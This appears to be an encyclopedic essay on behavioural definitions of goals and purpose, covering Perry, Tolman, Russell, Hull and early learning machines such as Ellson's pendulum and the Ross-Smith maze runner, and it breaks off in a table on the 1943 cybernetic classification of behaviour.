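# Behavioural accounts of goals: individuals, machines and groups

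## What is a goal, and why try to define it by behaviour?

A goal is a state or outcome toward which a system directs its behaviour. Teleology, from the Greek word for an end, is the old name for the study of such directedness. Cases such as a salmon leaping at a waterfall or a commuter running for a train have never been very controversial. Thermostats, growing plants, ant colonies and companies are harder, because people describe all of them as having aims but disagree about whether this is literally true.

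A behavioural account of goals is one proposal for settling such cases. On this account, whether a system has a goal depends on how it behaves, or would behave if circumstances changed. An observer who finds the right pattern of behaviour has therefore found the goal, without needing to know what the system thinks, or whether it thinks at all. Psychologists and philosophers, most of them American, developed the idea in the first decades of the twentieth century because they wanted to keep the notion of purpose while remaining scientific. They had difficulty saying which pattern of behaviour amounts to having a goal.

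### Four senses of "purpose"

When a dog chases a hare, "purpose" can mean the dog's own goal, which is to catch the hare. It can also mean the biological function of one of the dog's parts. The heart's function is to pump blood, although the heart itself has no goal. The dog's collar has a purpose only because somebody made it to hold a lead. A purpose can also be a conscious intention, such as the owner's when setting off to fetch the dog back.

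Functions are easy to mistake for goals. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, explains a function as an effect that reinforces or reproduces the feature or behaviour that caused it. The animal does not have to have an inner state that represents the effect. For example, natural selection has kept the leaf-tailed gecko's colouring because it hides the gecko from predators, but a gecko asleep on a trunk is not trying to hide.

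Philosophers call an artefact's purpose extrinsic because it comes from outside the artefact. A knife is for cutting because its maker or user wants to cut. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), a critical history of attempts to model living purpose on machines, traces the contrast with intrinsic purpose back to Aristotle and Kant, for whom organisms pursue their own growth, survival and reproduction through their own activity. Nahas complains that the behaviourists and later engineers neglected this distinction. The complaint has some force, because an observer who watches only what a machine does will not see who wanted it done.

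Conscious intention is much narrower than having a goal. Castelfranchi points out that somebody who decides to take a walk does not separately intend each bend of the foot, though every bend serves the walk. E. S. Russell, a Scottish marine biologist, went further in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), an abridged chapter from his 1945 book. He held that organisms in general strive toward ends, mostly without being conscious of striving and often without foreseeing the end.

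Castelfranchi keeps the word "goal" for an objective that an agent represents and that regulates its conduct. Using the word this way settles in advance whether a system must represent its goals, which the behaviourists wanted to leave open. It is safer to use the word more widely, so that an outcome can be a system's goal whether or not the system represents it.

### How can a future state explain a present action?

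A squirrel stores acorns in October in order to eat in January. This explains the storing by a later meal, but causes come before their effects, so the meal cannot have caused the storing. Philosophers call this the problem of backward causation. A more serious problem is that the explanation would be the same even if the squirrel died in December, before the meal could take place.

For people, the obvious explanation is that a present want causes the behaviour. A shopper walks to the baker's because she already wants bread. Explaining the squirrel's behaviour this way means crediting it with a mental picture of January, when the only evidence for that picture is that it stores food. Vitalists instead proposed a special force, or "entelechy", that steers living matter toward its ends, but this is no easier to observe.

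The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry argued in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) that purpose is not just causation read backwards. The view he rejected holds that causation is only a matter of laws, and that a law connects earlier and later states impartially, so one can calculate backwards as easily as forwards. His example was a falling body, whose velocity is v = gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time since the fall began. At the first moment the velocity is zero, however long the body still has to fall, and at the last moment it is positive, although no falling remains. So the velocity depends on the past of the fall and not on its future. A physicist can work out earlier velocities from a later one, but only because the later one depended on the earlier history.

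A process can end in a strikingly different state without happening for the sake of that state. A moving body comes to rest, water cools into ice, and, by the second law of thermodynamics, the energy of the universe spreads out until it can do no more work. Perry argued that the second law would describe a purpose only if each change of energy took place at least partly *because* it was a step toward dissipation. On his view, an action has a purpose only if its leading to one result rather than another helps explain why it happens. A behavioural account has to meet that requirement without treating a later event as the cause of an earlier one.

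Edwin Holt, who also taught at Harvard, tried to solve this problem by appealing to objects that exist now. Nahas retells Holt's 1915 thought experiment about a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side and a fin on the other that beats when light falls on the spot. The creature only turns in circles. With a second spot and fin added in mirror image, it swims toward the lamp, because each fin corrects the turn that the other began. The light is a present cause with a present effect, but nobody can describe what the creature is doing without mentioning the lamp. Holt took purpose to be this relation between a whole organism and something in its surroundings. His account works well for the lamp but less well for the squirrel, whose winter has not arrived. Holt could say only that complex behaviour responds to a larger and more comprehensive "situation".

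### Behaviourism as a method and as a doctrine

Behaviourists, whose best-known spokesman from 1913 was John B. Watson, wanted psychology to study what organisms do instead of what people report about their own minds. According to *Control*, Mills's (1998) history of the movement, the early behaviourists thought introspection was a futile and misleading way to gather data, and they wanted theories that would let them predict and control behaviour. Purpose was difficult for them to study because a rat cannot report its purposes, and two psychologists who disagree about what the rat wants cannot settle the matter by consulting their own intuitions. If they could define purpose by something they can both see, they could count it and use it in a prediction.

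The word "behaviourism" referred both to a method and to a claim about what minds are. *The Science of Life*, a popular survey of biology, distinguished the two. The method was to observe and measure only physical facts, as both Watson and the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov did. Watson's school had turned this method into an exclusive "doctrine", which held that the study of consciousness has no place in science and that conscious processes may not even exist.

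Mills draws finer distinctions among behaviourists. A methodological behaviourist defines each psychological term by the procedures that bring out its observable signs, and declines to discuss metaphysics. A radical behaviourist, of whom B. F. Skinner is the usual example, holds that the mental and the physical are identical and that a physical vocabulary can describe mental events completely. Logical behaviourists, who are mainly philosophers, claim that every statement about a mental state translates without loss into a statement about the behaviour to expect. Mills puts Watson among the methodological behaviourists, together with Edward Tolman, who studied maze learning in rats. That does not fit the portrait of Watson in *The Science of Life*, but Watson was not consistent, and Mills also finds Watson's theory of thinking plainly materialistic.

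An experimenter can treat behaviour as evidence for a goal without saying what a goal is. She can also hold that having a goal is nothing more than showing a certain pattern of behaviour. Only the second view is a behavioural account in the strict sense, and it needs a far better definition of a goal. If something that plainly has no goals shows all the marks of purpose, it is misleading evidence on the first view but a counterexample on the second.

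### The marks of purpose

William James made the basic observation in 1890. Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds a way round. James summed up the contrast as "the fixed end, the varying means", and most of the later lists elaborate it.

Perry asked what exactly varies with what. He called the simplest case compensatory adjustment. The environment disturbs the organism's state O by an amount E, and the organism's response R cancels the disturbance, so that O + E − R = O. Examples are coughing and breathing faster when the muscles give off too much carbon dioxide. Perry excluded a candle flame that regains its shape after a gust of wind, because the flame does nothing to counteract the gust. It regains its shape because the original causes operate as before once the gust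 stops.

A growing organism shows what Perry called progressive adjustment. Its state moves through an orderly series, and its response makes up whatever the environment leaves lacking. In his toy example, the environment contributes 1, 3, 5 and 2, the organism contributes 1, 0, −1 and 3, and the totals rise from 2 to 3, 4 and 5, on the way to a final 10. Finally, in preparatory adjustment, the response starts before the disturbance arrives, as when a bird flies south at the first autumn chill. The migration as a whole offsets the winter as a whole, though no single stretch of the flight offsets anything.

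Perry preferred not to call any of these adjustments purposive. Each obeys a rule of the form E + R = C, where C is a constant or orderly result, so anyone who knows the rule and the stimulus can deduce the response. The response produces the result but doesn't happen because of it. Natural selection could have left birds with such a rule even if no bird had ever acted for the sake of anything. Perry granted that it would not be nonsense to call this purpose, but he wanted to reserve the word for "plastic or modifiable adjustment". According to Nahas, Perry's later papers located this in learning by trial and error. A standing propensity keeps the animal trying and fixes what counts as success, and the animal adopts particular acts because they suit that end. This seems to meet Perry's requirement without backward causation, since the results of earlier attempts shape the present act. But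 the account depends on a propensity inside the animal, where no observer can see it.

Tolman, who had taken courses with Perry and Holt, made learning a test of purpose. In *Instinct and Purpose* (1920) he compared the organism with a simple slot machine and found two differences. An organism's response depends on its internal adjustment as well as on the current stimulus, and it changes with experience, as when a child learns the piano. By the time of his book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), he had two marks of purpose, persistence and docility, by which he meant teachableness. On this definition, an animal has a purpose if it keeps going until it reaches a certain place or condition and if it learns how to get there. The observer records the act of the whole animal, called "molar" behaviour, rather than the twitches of its muscles.

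Experimenters could measure both marks in mazes. Tolman's rats learned a path from a start box to a goal box, and when he later blocked the path, they found another. According to a reviewer of the 1932 book, experiments can show the same attributes even in *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism. Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, credits Tolman as the first to recognise that understanding animal behaviour requires concepts of purpose and knowledge that are open to experiment. Tolman later reduced the idea to a diagram of an imaginary animal, the "schematic sowbug".

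Russell drew his list from the whole of biology, wounds and embryos included. It has five rules:

1. Action ceases at the goal.
2. Short of the goal, action usually persists.
3. Action may vary. If one method fails, others may take its place, and where several methods normally work together, more of one can make up for a shortage of another.
4. Different routes and different beginnings can lead to the same goal, and the end-state is more constant than the way to it.
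5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

The rule about stopping is stronger than it looks. A beetle on its back struggles until it rights itself, but it also stops if given an object to cling to, so the struggle does not simply end on its own. Russell's rabbit example is better. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red cells until the count is normal, and it destroys cells if it has a surplus. If an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and quickly transfuses the same amount of blood back, neither process starts.

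As an example of persistence, he cited a northern flicker, a woodpecker that normally lays five to nine eggs, which laid 71 in 73 days while someone robbed its nest daily. His example of variation was *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives in a tube. It bends away from a stream of irritating particles. If the particles keep coming, it reverses the beat of its cilia, then contracts into the tube, and finally breaks loose and swims off. The order of the early steps is not fixed. A newt that has lost the lens of an eye can even grow a new one from the edge of the iris, a tissue that does not help form the lens in the embryo.

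Russell allowed that his rules hold normally but not always. I think any strict behaviourist would see a bigger weakness in the last rule, because it is more a conclusion about causes than something one could observe.

### The same marks, opposite conclusions

William McDougall was a British psychologist who took up a chair at Harvard in 1920. His earlier, shorter book *Psychology* was subtitled "The Study of Behaviour", and his *Outline of Psychology* (1923) listed the marks that distinguish behaviour from mechanical movement. Behaviour has a certain spontaneity, persists after the stimulus that started it has gone, varies in direction, ends once it has brought about a particular kind of change, prepares for the situation to come, and improves with repetition. The list includes Tolman's persistence and docility (which McDougall calls improvement), as well as Russell's rules about varying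 and stopping.

McDougall and Tolman nevertheless drew opposite conclusions. McDougall held that mechanism and purpose are incompatible, though Nahas remarks that it is unclear exactly what he meant by mechanism. He mocked comparisons of the brain to an automatic telephone exchange and of the human being to a very complicated penny-in-the-slot machine. He thought that psychologists who banned purpose brought it back under other names, such as "drive" and "motor set". McDougall took the marks to be symptoms of a striving behind the behaviour. Tolman objected to that step in *Behaviorism and Purpose* (1925). As Nahas describes the dispute, Tolman wanted to identify purpose in the behaviour itself, whereas McDougall inferred it from the behaviour.

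Tolman could not hold the position for long. His student Zing-Yang Kuo accused him of inferring purposes too, and by 1928 Tolman had conceded the point, adding that an inferred purpose was still objective as long as nobody defined it by how it feels. This was a larger concession than it sounds, because a purpose that has to be inferred from behaviour is presumably something other than the behaviour, so the account had begun to rely on something internal.

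The quarrel also suggests that the marks settle little on their own. McDougall and Tolman could have agreed about whether every rat persisted and learned, and still have disagreed about whether a machine could do the same. A machine that did both would be evidence against McDougall's view but not against Tolman's definition.

### Four test cases

A ball in a bowl, a clock, a thermostat and a homing torpedo put useful pressure on any definition of a goal.

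A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom, stops there, and returns if pushed. It reaches the same end from many starting points and recovers from disturbance, but hardly anybody believes that it has a goal. A definition that includes it is therefore too broad. Russell granted that a stone rolling downhill has an end point and that a physical system can reach the same equilibrium from different starting points, so he distinguished goal-directed behaviour by active persistence and the use of alternative means. Perry's verdict on the candle flame also applies to the ball, which has no extra mechanism for opposing a push and merely rolls back afterwards.

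Some writers accepted such cases. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937), Clark L. Hull admiringly quoted Albert Weiss's comparison of purposive behaviour to raindrops, which fall from leaf to leaf, run over or under the ground and somehow reach the ocean. Weiss held that calling the ocean their purpose means only that virtually every drop gets there. This can be read as showing that purpose is less special than it seems, or as a sign that the definition is faulty.

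A clock is orderly and useful, but its purpose belongs wholly to the people who want to know the time. When its spring runs down, it does nothing to wind itself up again. Perry remarked that a self-winding clock would resemble an organism in this respect.

A thermostat has some of the marks of a goal but not others. It switches a furnace on when the house is colder than the setting and off when the house is warm enough. It satisfies even the stricter form of Russell's rule about stopping, which the beetle illustrates, because the furnace shuts off whether the furnace or the sun has warmed the house. But it has no alternative means of heating the house if the furnace fails. Perry counted it as a genuine case of compensatory adjustment, and thought it irrelevant that people had designed it, because the same device might have arisen naturally. However, it does not learn, so it has no purpose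 in his restricted sense or in Tolman's.

A homing torpedo steers by signals from its target and turns when the target turns. It has been a stock example of purposeful behaviour since 1943, when Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed to explain purpose by negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal state drives the correction. The example also illustrates two senses of "purpose". The navy wants the torpedo to sink an enemy ship. A torpedo that locks on to the ship that fired it defeats that purpose but steers just as well, so if it has a goal of its own, that goal is not its designer's purpose.

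Tolman's docility criterion excludes all four objects, at least in their ordinary versions, but it may also exclude much of biology. Russell described wounds that close in the normal time even when one of the two main healing processes fails, because the other speeds up, and nothing in his account depends on learning. Anyone who loosens the definition to include wound healing has to explain why it still excludes the thermostat, or accept that it includes the thermostat too.

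Accounts of goals differ on what it is to have one. On a behavioural account, having a goal consists in a pattern of actual or possible behaviour, whatever produces the pattern. On a mechanistic account, it requires a certain kind of internal organisation, such as feedback control. On a representational account, it requires an inner state that stands for the outcome and guides behaviour toward it.

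## What machines did the behaviourists build, and what did they show?

If having a goal consists in behaving in a certain way, then a machine that behaves in that way has a goal. McDougall thought no such machine would ever exist, because he did not believe anyone could build one whose behaviour changed with experience. Between 1912 and 1939 a few inventors and psychologists in the United States tried to build or design machines with some of the marks of purpose. Their machines were crude (one stored its memory as heat in a glass tube), but building them meant deciding exactly what a machine would have to do to count as purposive.

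### The electric dog

The earliest of these machines could not learn. In 1912 Benjamin Miessner, an expert in radio control, and a mechanic named Joseph Broich built an "electric dog", a box on three wheels that followed a light around a room. They built it for the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr., who had sketched a light-seeking vehicle after reading the physiologist Jacques Loeb, according to *1912 – Seleno, the Electric Dog*, an article on the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo. Only one dog was ever built, according to the same article, and Miessner later borrowed it for the lectures that made it popular.

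Two lenses at the front of the box, which looked like large eyes, focused light onto two selenium cells, whose electrical resistance falls when light strikes them. Light on either cell started the driving motor. If only one cell was lit, an electromagnet also steered the rear wheel, and the box swung round until the other cell was lit too. When both cells were lit, it ran straight ahead at about three feet per second. It stopped if the light was too far away, and a switch that reversed the motor made it back away from the light.

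Loeb held that a moth's flight to a lamp is a "forced movement". Stronger light on one eye changes the tension of the muscles on one side of the body, and this turns the animal until both eyes receive the same amount of light. He thought Hammond's mechanical dog proved that movement which looks like instinct or volition can be purely physical. He also took the dog's success as support for his theory, because its builders had worked from it. He concluded that there was no more reason to credit the lower animals with sensations of brightness or with curiosity than to credit the machine with them.

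The dog shows that a thing can follow a light without feeling anything, assuming that selenium cells don't feel. It is much weaker evidence about moths, because a moth might trace the same path toward a lamp for quite different reasons. Loeb also had evidence from animals. Bradley Patten shone lights from opposite sides on blowfly larvae, which avoid light. When the lights were equally strong, the larvae crawled at right angles to the line between them. When one light was twice as strong as the other, they veered about 20 degrees toward the weaker one, and across 2,500 trails the angle grew steadily with the difference in strength. A person lost in the dark who saw two lit houses would walk to one of them, not to a point in between.

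Larvae that avoid light are not the best test, because an animal fleeing two lamps might sensibly steer a middle course. But Loeb reported similar results for barnacle larvae, which swim toward light. The dog should make the same compromise, since it is wired to run straight ahead whenever both cells are lit. The dog and the larvae balance the light on their two sides. When there is only one lamp, this happens to bring a light-seeker to it.

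### Hull's conditioning circuits

Clark Hull wanted machines that learned. Beach (1959) reports in the biographical memoir *Clark Leonard Hull* that when Hull was choosing a career, he looked for one that involved theory and would let him design automatic apparatus. Gondra (2009) dates the start of his behaviour theory to January 1925, when he heard the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka lecture at the University of Wisconsin. The Gestalt school was then attacking Watson's behaviourism. Hull decided that Watson's position was sound but poorly argued, and that he would make a better case for it.

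Hull started from Pavlov's conditioned reflex. A dog salivates when it gets food, and if a bell regularly rings just before the food arrives, the dog comes to salivate at the bell. *The Discovery of the Artificial* (Cordeschi, 1991) gives the fullest account of Hull's work on this reflex. In 1929 Hull and a young chemist, H. D. Baernstein, proposed that if non-living parts could perform the essential functions of the conditioned reflex, one could organise such units into a system that learned by trial and error. Learning, like flight, would then not require living tissue.

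Baernstein's circuit, which the two men described in full in 1931, used U-shaped tubes that held toluene and mercury. When a heating wire warmed a tube, the toluene expanded and pushed the mercury up until it touched a contact. It worked as follows:

1. One push button stood for food and lit a lamp, which stood for salivation. A second button stood for the bell, and at first it did not light the lamp.
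2. Holding down the bell button for a couple of seconds warmed the first tube, whose mercury rose and closed a contact.
3. Pressing the food button now lit the lamp as usual, but it also sent a current through that contact to the heating wire of a second tube.
4. The mercury in the second tube rose until it touched a wire from the bell button. From then on, and until the tube cooled, the bell button lit the lamp by itself.

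The order of pressing the buttons matters, as the order of bell and food does for Pavlov's dogs. If nobody has pressed the bell button before the food button, the first tube is cold and the food button cannot warm the second tube.

The circuit also raised a problem that Hull had not planned. He was interested in "redintegration", in which an animal trained on several stimuli together later responds to any one of them alone. Baernstein's second tube had another wire higher up, connected to a third button. If the experimenter trained the circuit with both neutral buttons together, either one would afterwards light the lamp, apparently by redintegration. But Cordeschi points out that the mercury would have reached the higher wire even if nobody had pressed the third button during training. The right description would then be irradiation, a different principle of Pavlov's, by which a response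 spreads to stimuli not used in training. The same performance therefore fitted two theories, and an observer could tell which applied only by knowing the wiring or by repeating the training with one button left out.

Robert Krueger, an electrical engineer, worked with Hull on a version that used storage cells in place of the tubes and removed some of this ambiguity. Training charged the cells, and pressing the bell button repeatedly without the food button discharged them, much as a dog stops salivating at a bell that no longer brings food (psychologists call this extinction). A discharged cell regained some of its charge with rest, as an extinguished reflex partly returns after a pause. After training with two stimuli together, each lit the lamp equally brightly on its own, but less brightly than both at once.

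### From reflexes to trial and error

Hull next tried to explain how an animal with several possible responses settles on the one that works. He imagined a hungry animal shut in a box, trying one thing after another. The sights and sounds around it change with each attempt, but the hunger stays, so the hunger becomes linked to every response. Responses that bring no food weaken by extinction, and the response that brings food gets stronger. Eventually the hunger triggers the successful response first. Although Hull had assumed only links that strengthen and weaken, he remarked that his imaginary animal showed "the persistence of effort at solution by means of varied response", which is close to what James had meant by a fixed end and varying means.

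Two researchers at Yale, George Bennett and Lewis Ward, built a small version in 1933. Their device had two lamps that never lit together, so after conditioning it gave one of two incompatible responses. In 1935 the psychologist Douglas Ellson hung a soft-iron pendulum on a spring in the middle of three electromagnets, X, Y and Z. When he closed the circuit, the strongest magnet pulled the pendulum over. Ellson chose Z, the weakest, to represent the goal. Whenever the pendulum touched a magnet, an automatic device changed the number of turns in that magnet's windings, weakening it if it was X or Y and strengthening it if it was Z. Each cycle of trials ended when the pendulum reached Z.

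Magnets X, Y and Z started at strengths of 100, 70 and 30. The pendulum went first to X, whose strength dropped to 70. X and Y were now tied. X won, as it did in every tie in Ellson's table, and dropped to 40. The pendulum then went to Y, which fell from 70 to 40, then to X, which fell to 10, and then to Y, which also fell to 10. Z was now the strongest at 30, and the pendulum reached it on the sixth trial.

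Each failure thus cost a magnet 30 units. Before the next cycle it regained 20 of them, so a failure left a lasting loss of 10, while each success added 10 to Z. After cycle I, for example, X had failed three times and went from 10 back up to 70, and Y had failed twice and went from 10 to 50. Ellson designed the pendulum to copy the predictions that Hull had worked out in 1930 for an imaginary organism:

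| Cycle | Ellson's magnets at the start (X, Y, Z) | Hull's organism at the start (X, Y, Z) | Order of responses in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100, 70, 30 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 | X X Y X Y Z |
| II | 70, 50, 40 | 2.2, 1.5, 1.3 | X Y X Z |
| III | 50, 40, 50 | 1.7, 1.2, 1.6 | X Z |
| IV | 40, 40, 60 | 1.4, 1.2, 1.9 | Z |

All thirteen responses come in the same order, but their strengths change slightly differently. In Hull's organism a weakened response recovers a little while the animal is trying another, whereas Ellson's magnets recovered only between cycles. In the organism's first cycle, for example, X climbs from 1.2 to 1.5 while Y is failing.

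Cordeschi suggests that this may be the first detailed match between intelligent performance in an organism and in an artificial model. That is a little generous, since the organism's performance was calculated from Hull's theory, not observed. Ellson showed that a machine could do what the theory predicted an animal would do. Experiments on animals would be needed to find out whether they make errors in anything like this order. Z wins the first cycle only because the alternatives have weakened, as nothing has strengthened it yet.

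### "Purpose involving a plan"

Hull wrote in 1930 that a psychologist who watched an animal learn by simple trial and error might well call its behaviour purposive, but that this was not the "type of purpose involving a plan". He thought that type would require a "radically new order of automaticity", though he saw no reason why it should be impossible.

Hull set out his proposal in *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930). Suppose that five events regularly follow one another and that the fifth is harmful. The animal reacts to each event in turn, and each reaction produces an internal sensation of movement. After enough repetitions, the sensation from one reaction is enough to set off the next, so the first event alone can start the whole series inside the animal. Hull described the animal as carrying about "a kind of replica" of that piece of the world. Because the inner series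 tends to run faster than the outer one, the animal can reach its fifth reaction, flight, before the fifth event arrives. On this view, foresight is a reaction to a present internal substitute for something that has not happened yet.

In such a series, each middle reaction serves only to trigger the next one. Hull called these reactions pure stimulus acts. As a home experiment, he suggested asking someone how he buttons his coat with one hand, while forbidding him to do it. The person's hand will often move toward the buttons and go through the motions before he can answer. Because these acts need only serve as signals, they can become smaller, and Hull thought they amounted to a rudimentary form of thought.

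The intermediate reactions in a series can also drop out. Hull explained this by a stimulus, such as hunger, that persists through the whole series and so becomes linked to every reaction in it. Links get stronger nearer the end, so he assumed that the stimulus's link to the second reaction has a strength of 2, to the third 3, to the fourth 4 and to the fifth 5. The sensation left by the first reaction adds another 2 to the second reaction, which usually follows it. The second reaction therefore has a total of 4 and the fifth has 5, so the animal jumps from the first reaction straight to the fifth. Similarly, a person who has recently multiplied 49 by 67 on paper may simply answer 3,283 when asked again.

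Hull then defined the purpose mechanism as this "persisting core of sameness" in the stimuli. Hunger fits the definition, but so does a steady red light, one of his own examples, which seems very unlikely to be part of a rat's purpose. The definition identifies something that helps hold a sequence of acts together, but doesn't specify what the acts are for.

Hull explained goals better with the anticipatory goal response. Part of the act of eating, perhaps a movement of the mouth, can occur without food, and hunger comes to trigger it early in an animal's search. Like every reaction, this response produces an internal stimulus, which becomes linked to the acts that previously led to food and so helps to produce them. The animal learned the response from past meals, so the future meal does not have to cause anything. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* Hull called the response the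 physical basis of expectation, intent and purpose. It let him avoid backward causation without requiring a stimulus from the goal to be present already, as the light is in Holt's lamp example.

As a result, Hull's definition of a goal no longer referred to outward behaviour alone. He could define a correct reaction as one that leads to reinforcement, which an observer can check. But he defined striving as varied behaviour that an "intent" directs toward one reinforcing state of affairs, and a goal as the state toward which an intent may direct behaviour. The intent is the anticipatory goal response, which Cordeschi describes as an internal preparatory response. By Hull's definition, two animals could make the same movements while only one of them was striving. This is already a mechanistic account of goals, although he wrote it in terms of stimulus and response.

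Hull predicted that a "psychic" machine equipped for pure stimulus acts could reach a freedom and spontaneity that designers of ordinary rigid machines could not conceive, but he never built one. He and Krueger had listed the anticipatory goal response among the problems for future machines, but according to Cordeschi the programme did not get beyond simple models of conditioning. Hull dropped it in the mid-1930s and did not explain why in his published notebooks.

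### A pattern detector, a maze runner and a paper sowbug

Another problem on the list was to make a machine respond to one combination of stimuli and ignore others. In 1931 the biophysicist Nicolas Rashevsky published a design that joined nine units of Baernstein's type in three groups of three. A sound would shake a membrane and send a pressure wave down a pipe to three gauges, and the position of each gauge would select one unit from its group. This allows 27 paths. Training would complete the circuit along the path that one sound had selected, so that afterwards only that sound would light the bulb.

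Rashevsky thought that a more complex machine might even learn a natural language, at "extraordinary expense and work". He also defended saying that such machines "know", "desire" and "try". He argued that someone who meets a machine from outside, without knowing what it is for, has no other way to describe behaviour that is complicated and hard to predict. This is a fair point about observers, but it makes the description depend on their ignorance, and a machine that has a goal still has it after someone reads its wiring diagram.

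Thomas Ross, an electrical engineer, and the psychologist Stevenson Smith finished the period's most famous maze-running machine in 1935. It was a motor-driven vehicle on three wheels, and its maze had twelve Y-shaped junctions, each with one blind arm. On its first run it went into every blind arm, backed out and continued. A disk inside it made one complete revolution over the course of the maze, and at each junction the mechanism raised or lowered one of twelve tabs to record a left or right turn. On the second run the tabs controlled the steering, and the vehicle reached the end without a mistake. Ross quoted the standard objection that this is intelligent behaviour and a machine could never do it, and replied that his machine did.

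Tolman's "schematic sowbug" of 1939, a woodlouse with an arc of light sensors across its front, existed only as a diagram. Endo and Arkin (2000), in *Implementing Tolman's Schematic Sowbug*, explain that two sets of internal quantities govern its movement. One set turns the animal towards a light, more strongly when it is hungry, and the turning tendency fades as it comes to face the light. The other set works like a pair of motors. A light on the left drives the right side harder, so the animal curves left as it moves forward. The strength of this forward drive depends on what Tolman called a hypothesis, which is roughly how far past experience has led the animal to treat this kind of stimulus as food. After bad experiences the hypothesis weakens and the sowbug stays where it is.

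Endo and Arkin programmed the main parts of this scheme in a simulation and then in a real robot. In the simulation, the sowbug turned to face the stimulus and approached if its hypothesis was strong enough. From the same starting conditions, it took different paths when its hypotheses differed. They say that, as far as they know, the sowbug was the first behaviour-based design suitable for a robot. The electric dog had steered itself by two light sensors 27 years earlier, but it had nothing corresponding to hunger or a hypothesis, and given the same lamp in the same place it should always have taken the same path.

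### What a working machine proves

Ross was clearer than most of his contemporaries about what these machines could show. As Cordeschi reports, Ross argued in 1938 that a machine that performs in a certain way proves that a machine can do so, but not that only this sort of machine can, because very different mechanisms can produce the same result. He called it a persistent mistake to suppose that whoever builds a learning machine must think it physically resembles a brain.

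This is an argument from sufficiency. If a motor and a disk are enough for some performance, then the performance does not require life or a soul. That is enough to answer McDougall's claim that machines cannot learn. But the argument lends little support to any particular theory of how animals learn, since a device that uses heated toluene and one that uses charged storage cells produce much the same conditioned reflex. For this reason, Loeb was wrong to claim that the electric dog confirmed his account of moths. Hull was sometimes tempted by similar reasoning. In 1937 he seemed to hold that his theory would be proved true if models behaved exactly as his axioms predicted.

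In the same address, though, Hull gave a stricter rule for deciding when a likeness is more than superficial. Two phenomena are essentially the same only if both follow from the same postulates by the same reasoning, and nobody can decide whether they do without a theory of each. For example, rainwater that falls into a hollow on its way to the sea sloshes back and forth and gradually settles. One could compare each slosh to a failed attempt and the settling to an animal giving up, but sloshing follows from the mechanics of fluids, and there is no reason to expect it to follow from laws of reinforcement. The rule therefore excludes both the water and the ball in the bowl, but applying it requires considering what explains the behaviour, not just the behaviour itself.

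Building a machine was also a quick way to expose a vague theory, whether or not the machine resembled an animal. J. M. Stephens, who proposed a mechanical test of a learning theory in the same year as Hull and Baernstein, accepted no explanation of animal learning that he could not imagine working in a machine.

A sufficiency proof depends, however, on how the performance is described. The Ross-Smith machine could run its maze without error the second time, better than most rats would, but it could not reach the end when the usual way was shut. Whether it learned the maze depends on which of these abilities counts as learning. James had already asked for a way round the wall in 1890, so it would be unfair to complain here, as defenders of machines often do, that critics change the definition of intelligence each time a machine satisfies it.

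### Changing the maze and moving the reward

All these devices did what their builders wanted. On a behavioural account, whether any of them had a goal of its own depends on what it would have done if someone had changed the task. The experimenters mostly did not test this, so the following answers are inferences from the designs.

The Ross-Smith machine does worst because its disk recorded turns by their order, not by where they led. If someone reversed the fourth junction between the two runs, the tabs would steer the vehicle into the blind arm. If someone set it down at the third junction with its disk at the starting position, it would make the turns for the first junction and stay out of step from there on. It would run the same course whether or not there was anything at the end. The goal of getting through the maze was Ross and Smith's. On its faultless second run, the machine was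 repeating a list of twelve turns, although an observer who saw only that run might describe it as heading for the exit.

The conditioning circuits had no goal, not even a borrowed one, because a response that has no consequences for the system cannot be a means to anything. Lighting the lamp changed nothing in the circuit's surroundings, and it did not make the experimenter any more likely to press the food button.

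Suppose Ellson had made X the pendulum's goal instead of Z after the fourth cycle, when Z stood at 70 and the other two magnets at 40. Under the rules that fit his table, the pendulum would go to Z and fail, leaving all three magnets at 40, and then go to X, which wins ties. In the next cycle it would try Z once more before X, and in the cycle after that it would go straight to X. Two mistakes are therefore enough to redirect it. It shows persistence and even docility, Tolman's two marks of purpose, though it has only three magnets to choose from. But reaching X or Z counts as success only because of how Ellson connected the strengthening device. Critics who think a real goal must come from the system itself will say that the goal was still Ellson's. Strict behaviourists cannot make this objection, because they do not consider where a pattern of behaviour came from. They have to accept the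 pendulum as purposive or find a further mark of purpose that it lacks.

Variety of means is one candidate. The pendulum has three possible movements and only one way of reaching each magnet. The sowbug can approach the light from any direction, and if food stopped accompanying the light, its hypothesis would weaken and it would stop approaching, which is a sensible adjustment to a change of reward. But if a pane of glass stood between the sowbug and the lamp, nothing in its design would take it round the edge. The electric dog wouldn't get round the glass either, and both machines would end up pressed against it, like James's iron filings against the card.

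The dog could nevertheless correct its course while it was running, which the maze machine and the pendulum could not do. If someone moved the lamp, the dog turned. Once Ellson's pendulum had started toward the wrong magnet, nothing could redirect it until it arrived. O. H. Mowrer, a psychologist who had worked with Hull, objected to treating learning from success and failure as automatic control in the full sense, because such learning changes what the system will do on a later occasion and does not correct the response while it is happening.

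## Can purpose be defined as control by feedback?

Automatic control, in Mowrer's full sense, means correcting an action while it is still going on. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it. The predictor was not a success, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth extended this idea to animals and people.

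### The classification of 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined behaviour broadly, as any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that is detectable from outside. They proposed studying it by comparing the thing's input (outside events that modify it) with its output (changes it produces outside). They then divided behaviour into two classes, divided one of those in two, and so on.

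| Division | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Does the thing itself supply the energy for its reaction? | A thrown object is passive, and so is a soaring bird |
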